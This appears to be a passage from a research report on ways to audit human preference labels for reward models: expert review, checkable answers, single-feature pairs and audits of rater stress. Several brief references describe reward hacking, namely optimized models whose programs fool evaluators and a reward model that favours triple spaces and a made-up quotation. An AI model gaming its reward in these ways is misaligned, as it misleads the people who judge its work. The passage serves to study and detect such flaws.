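**Expert review** covers the widest range of answers but is slow. Checking both programs in 194 pairs takes about 65 hours at ten minutes per program. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had ten minutes per program and still misjudged 31% of the original model's programs and 46% of the optimized model's. Experts may also disagree on the correct label. *Mitigating Reward Hacking* cites research in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when they rated language models' responses, even with a shared rubric.

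**Checkable answers** cost little per label once the checks exist, and they are the least likely to reflect the raters' tastes. A developer can mix tasks with checkable answers into the raters' ordinary work to estimate their error rate, as long as the responses come from the current policy. The choice of check matters. In the length-penalty experiment, multiple-choice questions missed the loss of accuracy that the other questions revealed. The tasks also have to be suitably difficult. Afrin and Shihab tried to use programming problems as an exact check, but their small model solved none of them, so the check could not separate better answers from worse ones. The estimated error rate also may not apply to tasks without checkable answers, since raters who resist flattery when judging arithmetic may still be swayed by it when judging advice about a divorce.

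**Pairs that differ in one feature** give the clearest evidence about that feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' study of jargon and length showed. But the sample must be large enough. With the 100 pairs per feature used in that study, an audit would detect a true preference of 60% only about half the time. Automated searches can suggest features that a developer might overlook. Lamparth and colleagues describe a search that tested 17 candidate features on the reward model from their training experiment. The reward model favoured ten that a language-model judge rated negatively, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official. The judge may also be biased, so people should check the search results.

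**Audits of rater conditions** look for a cause of bias instead of judging the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who proposed that stress changes what raters prefer, suggest checking whether choices drift during a work shift, after distressing material or when the guidelines change. Choices that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and guidelines, would count against their hypothesis. These checks require a record of who each rater was, when they worked and what they had already seen. Datasets often include timestamps, but rater identities are less reliable and exposure histories are usually missing.

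Good records can make a bias much easier to detect. In one illustration, stress affects 20% of labels and raises the overall preference for comforting answers from 50% to 53%, which takes about 2,200 labels to detect. If the developer knows which raters were under stress, it can detect the difference between unstressed raters (50%) and stressed raters (65%) with about 170 labels from each group. This would show that stress changes raters' choices, but someone would still have to decide which group judged better. The comparison also would not detect a fondness for flattery that raters have whether or not they are stressed.
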